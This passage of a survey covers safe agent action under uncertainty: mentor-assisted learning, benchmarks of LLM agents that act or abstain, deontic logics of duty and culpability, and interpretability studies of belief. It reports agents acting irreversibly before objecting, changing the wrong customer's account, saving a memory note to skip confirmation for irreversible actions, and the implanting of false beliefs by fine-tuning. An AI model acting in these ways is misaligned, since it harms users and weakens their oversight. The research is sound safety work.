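This model always compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If the agent wrecks a pump in the first round, it is then compared with a mentor who also has a wrecked pump, although the mentor would never have wrecked it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state, and what each faces afterward depends on its own actions.

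Without help, no learner can guarantee good results in this setting. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent can ask a mentor, can generalize locally and has a learnable class of policies, then its average shortfall in reward per round and its rate of asking both approach zero. This holds even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

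They start with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives an answer in every round, and show that it still works when answers are only occasional. They then make it avoid catastrophe by having it ask about unfamiliar states. They also show that any algorithm with this guarantee earns high reward. An agent can fall short of the mentor by reaching worse states or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff that generalises locally, and the chance of moving into any particular set of states is one such payoff, so the agent's path cannot drift too far from the mentor's.

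The agent may still need to ask an impractical number of questions. The number grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a million rounds would ask in about 3 percent of them if n is 1 and about 53 percent if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent data in advance could greatly reduce this number.

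### When asking or waiting does not help

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor's small risks add up to a large one, the agent's may too. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for some high-stakes use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never accidentally cause a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. It may therefore be safer for the agent to ask what the mentor would do than to ask the mentor to approve an action the agent proposes.

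An agent can work out the value of a fallible mentor's advice the same way it does for a gauge reading. If asking costs 0.1 and the mentor judges correctly nine times in ten, independently of the first gauge, the advice is worth as much as the second reading. The agent should then wait without asking if an accident costs more than 288. Advice is worth less when it is delayed. If the mentor takes two steps to answer, an agent that asks at step 1 gets the answer at step 3, when the plant has already vented the pipe. The algorithms above assume that the answer arrives in the same round as the question.

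Dangerous situations that look familiar are a harder problem. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, and they note that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. They also assume that the agent observes the full state. Suppose two pipes show the same gauge reading, but a technician can hear one hissing and would open the valve only on the quiet one. An agent that can't hear the hiss treats the hissing pipe as familiar and opens its valve without asking. A better measure of distance would not help, because the agent's local state is the same for both pipes.

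Abstaining may also do harm. Suppose someone is trapped, which raises the harm of waiting from 1 to 100. After one "low" reading, the agent should open the valve at once if the harm of an accident is below about 505, check first if it is between 505 and about 32,500, and wait if it is higher. If the harm of an accident is 300, the agent should now open the valve immediately, whereas it should have waited when the harm of waiting was 1.

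### Do language-model agents check or ask?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task has a single change, such as conflicting evidence or a missing tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent must get both tasks right to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs. All 17 models predate the strongest ones now available.

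On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1 percent of those where they should abstain. They were no more likely to refuse tasks that involved changing something than tasks that involved only getting information. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74 percent of the failures occurred after it had appeared in a tool's output. Some agents acted before objecting. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

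*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the definition of knowledge used in epistemic logic. An agent may act only if its observations establish every claim the action relies on, the user has settled the doubt, or the agent discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the action. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations under that name. Across 16 such tasks, 36 earlier models acted in 20 percent of runs when the search listed both records, and in 54 percent when it showed one record and stated that there were two. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted in either case, and when the search showed only one of the two records, they always looked up the other.

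Those three models did no better than the others when the search returned only one record and gave no sign of another. They acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs, about as often as when only one record existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same in both situations, it is equally likely to act in both before it asks a question, just as the guesser is in runs L and H.

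Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a test of retail agents. When the search returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. When the search required a street address before returning any account, the 13 models never changed the wrong account and completed as many tasks as when there was only one customer. Asking the user helped only if the answer could distinguish the accounts. The two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after questioning which account was right. Ten of these changes came after the user gave an answer that could not identify the account, and none came after an answer that did.

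An agent may also learn not to ask. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before deleting one minor file, and the user told it to "just do it". The agent then saved a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Without the note, the agent did nothing unsafe in ten trials of a later, riskier task.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way for agents to check their actions more effectively. Before each action that would change something, the agent predicts the result, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one against what it has already seen or can look up. It acts only if it has ruled them all out. This resembles the definition of knowledge, except that the agent rules out only the possibilities it has thought of. On difficult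 AppWorld tasks, the method raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model could reason at length first, and by 25.2 points when it could not.

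## What an agent ought to do given what it knows

Someone has to write down an agent's duties before it acts, and after an accident someone may have to decide whether it met them. The logics described so far can express requirements on a system, but they have no symbol for "ought". *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, adds this symbol. In its standard form, "it ought to be that φ" means that φ is true in every ideal world. This definition does not mention agents, choices or knowledge.

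### Ranking an agent's choices

*STIT logic*, short for "sees to it that", describes an action by what it guarantees. Its models are trees. Each branching point is a *moment*, and a *history* is a complete path through the tree, much like a run. The agent's choice at a moment narrows down the histories that pass through that moment, and chance or other agents determine which of the remaining histories occurs. An agent *sees to it that* φ if φ is true in every history its choice leaves open.

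Horty's *Agency and obligation* (1996) used this framework, developed by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, to define what an agent ought to do. In the version in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), every history has a value. One choice is at least as good as another if none of its outcomes is worse than any outcome of the other. A choice *dominates* another if it is at least as good as the other but not vice versa. An agent ought to see to it that φ if every undominated choice guarantees φ.

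A gambler can keep five roubles or stake them on a toss that pays ten or nothing. In the best history, the gambler stakes the money and wins, so "it ought to be that the gambler bets" is true. But neither choice dominates the other, so it is not true that the gambler ought to bet. Ramírez Abarca explains in *Logics of Responsibility* (2023) that Horty used this kind of example to argue against defining what agents ought to do by what ought to be the case.

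Suppose that for the maintenance agent at step 1, opening the valve is worth 10 if the pipe is safe and 0 if it is under pressure, and waiting until step 3 is worth 5. In run L the agent ought to open the valve, and in run H it ought to wait. What the agent ought to do here doesn't depend on what it knows, so the guesser does what it ought to do whenever the pipe is safe.

### A bet on a hidden coin

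Adding the operator K is not enough to fix this. In a puzzle from John Horty and Eric Pacuit, a coin lies hidden on a table. An agent wins €10 if it bets correctly on which side is up, and otherwise gets nothing. Whichever side is up, betting on it is the only undominated choice, so the agent ought to win, and it knows this. It can win, because one of the available bets is correct. But it cannot *knowingly* win, so knowing that it ought to win does not help it choose a bet.

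The maintenance agent might stand between two valves, know that exactly one of the pipes is safe, and have orders to open the valve on that pipe. As with Moore's safe, the agent can perform the required action but does not know which action that is.

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) solves the puzzle by distinguishing an action from its type. Opening a particular valve at noon today is an action, and "open the left valve" is a type that the agent can carry out at many moments, with different results. An agent knowingly sees to it that φ if the type of action it performs guarantees φ at every moment it cannot tell apart from the present one. "Bet on heads" guarantees a win when the coin shows heads but not when it shows tails, so an agent that cannot tell which side is showing does not knowingly win, even if it bets on heads and wins.

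In *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019), Horty uses action types to define an *epistemic ought*. One type now dominates another if it is at least as good at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from the current one, and the reverse is not true. The agent epistemically ought to see to it that φ if every undominated type guarantees φ at all those moments. The table applies both definitions to three versions of the bet, which differ in what the agent gets for not betting.

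| Payment for not betting | Standard ought | Epistemic ought |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | Bet and win | Bet, on either side |
| €5 | Bet and win | No duty to bet or to refrain |
| €10 | No duty to bet or to refrain | Do not bet |

When refraining pays €10, a correct bet counts as equally good under the standard ought because it would also pay €10. This ignores that only refraining is sure to pay that much.

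Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, object that Horty and Pacuit's solution has technical drawbacks. In Horty and Pacuit's models, an agent can be uncertain about which moment it is in, but it cannot know which action it is performing there. The models also require all the moments that an agent cannot tell apart to offer the same types of action, and no formula of the logic can express this requirement because its language does not mention types. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca instead group the histories that the agent cannot tell apart, so that "betting on heads when the coin shows heads" and "betting on heads when it shows tails" belong together, and then compare the groups. The resulting *subjective ought* gives the same verdicts on the puzzles and satisfies a strong form of "ought implies can", in which an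 agent can knowingly do whatever it subjectively ought to do. *Doing Without Action Types* also argues that the types are unnecessary. It illustrates the distinction between causal and epistemic ability with an agent that has to draw the queen of diamonds from a face-down pack. The agent has the causal ability to draw it, but not the epistemic ability.

### When dominance gives no answer

Without a gauge, the maintenance agent cannot tell runs L and H apart at step 1. Opening the valve is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other, while waiting is worth 5 in both. Neither action dominates, so the epistemic ought does not require the agent to wait. This would be true even if an accident were a million times worse, because dominance depends only on the order of the values. If waiting loses no value and is also worth 10 in both runs, it dominates opening, and the agent ought to wait. The epistemic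 ought therefore supports the rule "open only if you know that the pressure is off" only when waiting loses no value.

The *miners problem* shows the same gap. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, floodwater is coming, and the rescuers do not know which shaft the miners are in. All ten survive if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten die if they block the wrong one, and one dies if they block neither. Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither. Yet if the miners are in shaft A the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B the rescuers ought to block B, which seems to imply that they ought to block one or the other. According to Ramírez Abarca, this reasoning rests on a confusion between two senses of "ought". The rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft with the miners in it, but they have no subjective duty to block either shaft, because they do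 not know which one to block.

That removes the contradiction, but dominance still doesn't imply that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, because saving nine for certain is worse than saving ten and better than saving none. If they go by expected value, they ought to block neither. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, use an agent's probabilities in this way to determine its duties. Under this approach, the agent ought sometimes to open the valve without looking. If one pipe in five is under pressure, opening is worth 8 on average and waiting is worth 5. If we lower the value of an accident from 0 to −100, opening is worth −12 and the agent ought to wait.

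Philosophers of language also use the miners problem to test theories of what "ought" means in ordinary speech. Dowell (2025) surveys this work in *Deontic Modal Expressions*.

### "The agent ought to know that it is safe"

A plant manager might prefer to write the duty as "The agent ought to know that the pressure is off before it opens the valve." In 1967, Lennart Åqvist pointed out that duties to know things have a strange consequence in standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* explains it with the example of a bank guard called Jones.

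1. A robbery is taking place, and Jones ought to know that it is.
2. Whatever Jones knows is true, so "Jones knows that a robbery is taking place" entails "A robbery is taking place."
3. In standard deontic logic, if φ entails ψ, then "it ought to be that φ" entails "it ought to be that ψ".
4. Therefore, a robbery ought to be taking place.

In the same way, "The agent ought to know that the pressure is off" entails "The pressure ought to be off." The manager meant to set a requirement for the agent but has set one for the plant, which may need the pressure on until step 3. The result is absurd for faults, because "The agent ought to know that a pipe has burst" entails "A pipe ought to have burst."

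One reply is to give up the principle in step 3, which Blumberg and Hawthorne call Inheritance in their paper of the same name. A well-known case against it concerns Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. Ideally he would accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, and nobody else will either. Many people would say that he ought to accept and write, but not that he ought to accept. But without the principle, we can no longer infer from "The agent ought to shut the valve and lock it" that the agent ought to shut the valve. Blumberg and Hawthorne find evidence on both sides and argue that existing theories do not account for all of it.

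The manager can avoid the problem more easily by requiring the agent to know *whether* the pressure is off. Knowing whether it is off means knowing that it is off or knowing that it is on, which entails only that the pressure is either off or on.

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, replies to Åqvist by applying "ought" only to actions. If an agent ought to *knowingly* keep the valve shut, it follows that it ought to keep the valve shut, as we would want. The unwanted inference returns if the agent ought to see to it that it knows a pipe has burst, because it then ought to see to it that the pipe has burst. This is harmless if the pipe has already burst, because in basic STIT logic an agent counts as seeing to anything that is true whatever it chooses, so it fulfils this supposed duty automatically. Broersen also defines a stricter, *deliberative*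 version of "sees to it that", which excludes results that were already inevitable and blocks the inference.

The earlier requirement G(f → F K P f) avoids the paradox because it contains no "ought" and the agent has to learn of a fault only in runs where one occurs.

### Duties that arise with information

Some duties depend on whether the agent knows a fact, unlike the guard's, which depends on the fact itself. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006), describe a doctor, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma has no duty to treat him until she learns of his illness, for example from his daughter Ann.

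Their models are equivalent to interpreted systems, and they assume synchronous perfect recall. An action is *good* at a point if every best continuation includes it, and an agent has a duty to perform an action if the agent knows that the action is good. In one example, a history has value 2 if Sam is well and Uma leaves him alone, 1 if she treats him when he is ill or embarrasses herself by offering to treat him when he is well, and 0 if he is ill and goes untreated. Before Ann speaks, Uma cannot rule out that Sam is well, so she doesn't know that treating him is good. Ann never lies about this, so when she tells Uma that Sam is ill, Uma can rule out the histories in which he is well and acquires a duty to treat him.

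Ann has a duty too, because Uma will treat Sam only if somebody tells her. Her duty depends on what Ann knows about Uma. If Ann had good reason to think Uma would ignore the message, Ann would have no duty to send it.

A duty of this kind cannot disappear when the agent learns more, because an action that is good in every history the agent considers possible is still good after new information rules some of them out. Yet a doctor about to inject a drug should stop if a nurse tells her that the patient is allergic to it. Pacuit and colleagues call her original duty a *default obligation*. It rests on the most plausible histories, in which patients do not have the allergy, and she loses it when she learns that this patient is an exception. Grossi and colleagues (2021) develop a logic for duties that change, whether because the agent learns something or because the facts change.

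When several people know that help is needed, it can happen that none of them has an individual duty to give it. Someone alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning has a default obligation to help. In a crowd of 50, each person knows that somebody should help, but in some of the best histories someone else does, so nobody has a duty to do it personally. If several maintenance agents can see the same leak, the plant should therefore assign one of them to close the main valve.

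The definition of a good action is flawed because it depends only on the best continuations. If the gambler's coin has already landed, the definition works well, since betting on heads is good in some of the possible histories and bad in others. But if the toss comes after the bet, the best continuation is one in which the gambler bets and wins. The gambler knows this, and so has a duty to bet under this definition. Horty meant his dominance ordering to avoid this result.

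Ramírez Abarca points out that doctors may know a patient is bleeding, and so have a duty to stop the bleeding, but have an excuse if they don't know how. Pacuit and colleagues' logic concerns the information that creates a duty, whereas the subjective ought concerns the practical knowledge needed to fulfil it.

### Whether there is a duty to find out

If an agent has a duty only once it has the relevant information, it can avoid the duty by staying uninformed. Pacuit and colleagues do not accept ignorance as an excuse from a hospital whose patient has a heart attack, because a hospital has a duty to be aware of its patients' condition at all times. They leave this duty out of their formal analysis, but say that the hospital has to set up procedures to ensure that its staff know when a patient needs treatment.

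Their definition cannot easily produce a duty to look, because a history's value does not show whether the agent was careful or lucky. Reading the gauge is good only if every best continuation includes it. But in run L, opening the valve without looking turns out just as well as looking first, and in run H, waiting without looking does too.

We get a better answer by applying Horty's comparison to whole plans instead of single actions:

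| Plan | Value in run L | Value in run H |
|---|---|---|
| Open at step 1 without looking | 10 | 0 |
| Wait until step 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Read the gauge, open on "low", otherwise wait | 10 | 5 |

Reading the gauge dominates both of the other plans, so the agent ought to read it. This argument doesn't require probabilities, but it holds only if reading the gauge doesn't itself lower the agent's utility. If it does so at all, waiting is slightly better in run H, and reading no longer dominates waiting. Whether the agent ought to read the gauge then depends on the probabilities and utilities, as in the calculations for a second gauge.

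### Grades of culpability

After an accident, we have to decide how much the agent's ignorance reduces its blame. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a guilty act. Broersen starts from the grades of culpability in American law, which from highest to lowest are acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Under *strict liability*, the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

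He leaves out purpose, because his logic does not represent intentions, and expresses the other grades as different duties. Let φ be the lawful outcome, here that no valve opens under pressure. Each duty says that the agent commits a violation whenever a certain condition holds:

- *Strict liability*: the agent does not see to it that φ, written ¬[a]φ.
- *Recklessly*: the agent does not knowingly see to it that φ, written ¬K[a]φ.
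- *Knowingly*: the agent knowingly sees to it that φ is false, written K[a]¬φ.

The formulas also suggest a grade between "recklessly" and "knowingly" that the law does not list. Its condition is K¬[a]φ, meaning the agent knows it is not ensuring φ. The table shows which duties an agent violates at step 1.

| What the agent does | Strict liability | Recklessly | In-between grade | Knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
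| Opens a safe valve without looking | no | yes | no | no |
| Opens a pressurised valve without looking | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reads "high", unlocks the valve and leaves it for anyone to open | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reads "high" and opens the valve | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In this example, the strict-liability duty amounts to the rule "open only if the pressure is off", and the duty not to be reckless to the knowledge rule, "open only if you know the pressure is off". If an agent guessed that the pressure was off and was right, a court trying a crime that requires actual harm would acquit it, but an inspector could still discipline the agent for taking the risk.

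Under Broersen's condition for recklessness, an agent that opens the valve when a fallible gauge reads "low" counts as reckless, however small the risk. The rule-writer can avoid this by replacing K with a threshold, as in the belief rule.

Broersen groups negligence with strict liability, because neither depends on what the agent knew. Negligence, unlike strict liability, depends on what a reasonable person would have realised. An inspector could model this by asking what the reader would have known in the guesser's place. In run H, the reader would have seen "high", so the guesser was negligent. If the gauge had stuck on "low", the reader would have opened the valve too, and the guesser's failure to look would have made no difference.

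An agent may also plead that it had no choice or that it did not know the rule. Broersen's example of the first excuse is a man who is thrown from a building and kills the person he lands on. He knows what is happening but cannot prevent it, so he is excused under the deliberative version of "sees to it that". Under the conditions above, not knowing the rule does not excuse the agent, in keeping with the principle that ignorance of the law is no defence. For rule-writers who want to allow this excuse, Broersen also gives versions in which the agent must know that it is committing a violation. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds beliefs and intentions, which a judge needs to distinguish an agent that meant to cause an accident from one that merely knew it would.

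None of these duties can distinguish an agent that considered the risk and took it from one that never thought about the pressure, because in the logic both know that they do not know the pipe is safe. The law calls the first case recklessness and the second negligence, but telling them apart requires evidence about the agent's internal reasoning.

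## Whether a learned agent uses the knowledge ascribed to it

The operator K does little to explain why an agent opened a valve. K can ascribe knowledge even to a lamp switch, and K(off) can be true when a maintenance agent opens a valve without taking the pressure into account.

### Knowing a message without being able to read it

An agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, even those that are hard to work out, because K depends only on which facts hold at the points that look the same to the agent. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true at all of these points, then so is ψ. Logical truths hold at every point, so the agent knows those too. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review attempts to avoid this result.

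Suppose the gauge on the pipe adds random digits to its reading, "low" or "high", and encrypts the result with a public key. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but decrypting takes a private key, which the agent lacks. (Without the random digits, the agent could encrypt both words itself and see which one matched.) Two different readings can never produce the same encrypted message, because the holder of the private key could not then tell which reading it stood for. Now suppose the agent receives an encryption of "low" at step 1. Whenever it receives that same message at step 1, the reading is "low" and the pressure is off. K(off) is therefore true, although the agent has no practical way of finding out that the pressure is off.

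Whether K(off) is true depends on the type of encryption. If the gauge used a secret key that the agent had never seen, some other key might turn "high" into the same message, and K(off) would then be false. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* discusses this way of representing encryption and notes that it does not directly capture limits on computation.

Ignoring computation does no harm when K is a necessary condition for acting, as in the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem. If K(off) is false, the agent needs a better gauge, and a faster processor would not help. Moses applies the condition even to a jellyfish that never stings itself. The cell that fires the sting must "know" that it is not stinging the jellyfish's own body, so a biologist can ask what mechanism provides this information.

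The definition misleads anyone who treats K(off) as evidence of the agent's reasons. Suppose the guesser receives the encrypted reading and opens the valve without trying to decrypt it. K(off) is true when it does so in run L, so an inspector who sees only that run could not fault it under the knowledge rule, but could fault the original guesser. The new guesser breaks the rule only in run H, where it opens a valve under pressure.

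Even a correct agent may be unable to use all the knowledge ascribed to it. Halpern and Pucella cite a 1988 result by Moses and Mark Tuttle that acting optimally in a distributed system can require knowledge that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute unless P = NP.

### Adding computation to the definition

At each point, Fagin and Halpern's logic of *awareness* (1988) gives the agent a set of formulas that it is aware of. The agent *explicitly* knows φ if K φ is true and φ is in this set. The modeller decides what belongs in the set. The agent without the private key may explicitly know that the pressure is off if being aware of *off* means having the concept of pressure, but it does not if being aware means having worked out the answer.

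In Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *algorithmic knowledge* (1994), the agent has an algorithm that takes a formula and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows φ if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. The algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when K φ is true and "No" only when K φ is false. Soundness matters for the pipe rule because an algorithm that always returned "Yes" would let the guesser open any valve.

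Moses's *resource-bounded knowledge* (1988) requires only that some algorithm in a given class, such as the polynomial-time algorithms, could compute the answer, without specifying which one. For the pipe, the same algorithm has to be correct in every run, since one that always returned "Yes" would be correct in run L. It also has to work for longer and longer keys, because with a single fixed key, a fast algorithm could contain a table of every possible message and its meaning.

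The table rewrites the pipe rule using each definition. A(off) means that the agent is aware of *off*, X(off) means that the agent's sound algorithm returns "Yes", and R(off) means that some polynomial-time algorithm could establish *off*.

| Definition | Pipe rule | Does the agent without the private key know *off* at (L, 1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | G(open → K off) | Yes |
| Awareness | G(open → (K off ∧ A off)) | Depends on what "aware" means |
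| Algorithmic | G(open → X off) | No, if its algorithm returns "?" |
| Resource-bounded | G(open → R off) | No, if no such algorithm can break the encryption |

These definitions also help with secrecy. A system violates the earlier rule G ¬K P s as soon as an eavesdropper receives the secret encrypted with a public key, because the eavesdropper then knows the secret in the standard sense. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* describes a sound algorithm for an eavesdropper that can take messages apart and decrypt those it has the key for, but cannot break the encryption. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* includes both kinds of knowledge in one language, so one can write that an honest agent knows, in the standard sense, that the eavesdropper cannot compute the secret.

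Algorithmic knowledge is informative about a real agent only if the algorithm in the model describes what that agent computes. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite list of formulas, even a contradictory one, there is a model in which the agent algorithmically knows exactly those formulas. Even if the model has the right algorithm, an agent might run it, ignore the result and open the valve because it is noon. The agent would still comply with the rule in any run where the algorithm happened to return "Yes".

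If a person wrote the agent's program, an engineer can read it to see what the agent computes and whether the result affects the valve. For a trained neural network, researchers have to find this out by experiment.

### Four claims about a trained agent

Suppose a trained agent receives a job sheet along with the gauge reading. Throughout its training, the sheet said "routine" whenever the gauge showed "low" and "special" whenever it showed "high". The agent now reads "routine" and "low" and opens the valve. Someone who says that it "knew the pipe was safe" could mean any of four things:

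| Claim | Test | How the claim can be true of an agent that acts on the job sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The information is in the input. | Work out K(off) from the possible runs. | The agent receives the reading but ignores it. |
| Someone can decode it from the network's activations. | Train a probe. | The network represents the reading but does not use it. |
| It influences the action. | Change the reading, or overwrite its representation inside the network. | This claim is false of such an agent. |
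| The agent reports it. | Ask the agent. | The agent mentions the reading when asked, but did not act on it. |

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A *probe* is a separate, simple model that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers. The most direct test of influence is to show the agent a "routine" sheet with a reading of "high". If it still opens the valve, the reading did not determine its action. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the same kind of test inside a network, where researchers remove or change the information and check whether later computations change as expected.

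### Information that a network holds but does not use

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00, explaining essentially all the variation. They overwrote the value along the energy direction with the value from another state and let the network finish its prediction. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. A model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters gave a similar result, with an R² of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.06 at its narrowest layer.

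The pendulum network could predict the next state without using the energy, because the current state determines the next one. Liao and Cao also trained a new output layer, on the same frozen activations, to predict how far the pendulum would swing. Overwriting the energy now changed the prediction, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that a network's training objective determines whether it uses what it represents. But the experiment shows only that a new output layer can use the energy, not that the original network would have done so. Liao and Cao acknowledge that a network may hold several copies of the same information, in which case overwriting one direction would underestimate how much the network uses that information.

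Other networks show a similar gap between what probes can recover and what affects the output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Probes recovered many facts about the puzzles, but removing these facts from the activations had little effect, often no more than removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise finds that many of the features a probe relies on have little effect on the model's true-or-false answers.

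A probe's success or failure in reading information from a network does not prove whether the network uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but altering those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, altering them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

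In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a planted wrong intermediate result. A probe distinguished the problems with planted errors from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error but do not act on it. The result doesn't quite show this, because if the probe gives a strong signal for every planted error, that signal cannot predict which errors a model will recover from, even if the model uses it.

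### Changing a belief inside the network

There is also evidence that networks use what they represent. The early work involved small networks trained for one purpose. In 2023, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained on moves in the game Othello. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small networks on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, random processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. The networks' activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is equivalent to the set of possible states with a probability attached to each.

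In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in six open language models not trained for the task. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of the hidden states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

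Balcells and colleagues then overwrote these probabilities at the last ten letters with those a different sequence would have produced. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions shifted towards the letters that the inserted probabilities implied, and were sometimes as accurate for those letters as an unmodified model's predictions are for real data. Inserting random probabilities did not do this. But the probabilities of the hidden states also determine those of the next letter, so the intervention may have worked by changing the prediction directly. It is unclear whether the rest of the represented belief influences what the models predict later.

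A network can also keep its beliefs about different agents separate. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. The network represented each agent's hidden state in a different part of its activations. When they inserted a false belief about one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to those that would be correct if that belief were true. They could not steer the network effectively for some of the processes they tried.

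In the experiment closest to the valve problem, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. Their paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compares Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with those on 25 where the preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, on 500 new questions. The model normally abstained on 28.2 percent of questions. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

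This direction in the activations clearly drives abstention, but it may not represent only confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the direction may include a general inclination to abstain. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of these shifts includes the probability the model assigns to abstaining. A better test would use a direction derived from questions where the model could not abstain.

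### When the evidence changes

Researchers can test whether an agent's knowledge influences its actions by changing what the agent observes, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes to look for a knife. In the standard sense, the agent knows where a knife is, because the observation is in its local state.

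Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation. They measured the agent's beliefs by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. After acting, the agents typically formed a strong but false expectation about the result, and they barely changed their answer when an observation contradicted it. When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the situation, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded more often. These cases show how the failure happens but not how common it is, because Wang and colleagues selected only cases where it occurred.

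As a remedy, they had agents state what they expected, compare it with what they observed, and write down an updated belief before acting. Success rates rose by 4 to 32 percentage points for a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. For the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, which already reasoned before each action, the gain was only 1 to 3 points.

### Criteria for calling it belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief:

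- *Accuracy*: it is usually right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts fit together, for example on a statement and its negation.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when it produces an output.

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The representation of energy in Liao and Cao's pendulum network is accurate but fails the criterion of use.

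Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can believe something false. They implanted 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They checked whether the model applied each claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement. When they put the claim in the prompt, the model used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. After training on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the claim, the model usually kept the belief, even when told that its training had included something false.

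Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Whether the model "believes" the law therefore depends on the task. Similarly, an agent might answer questions about pipe safety correctly but act on a different assumption when it operates the valve.

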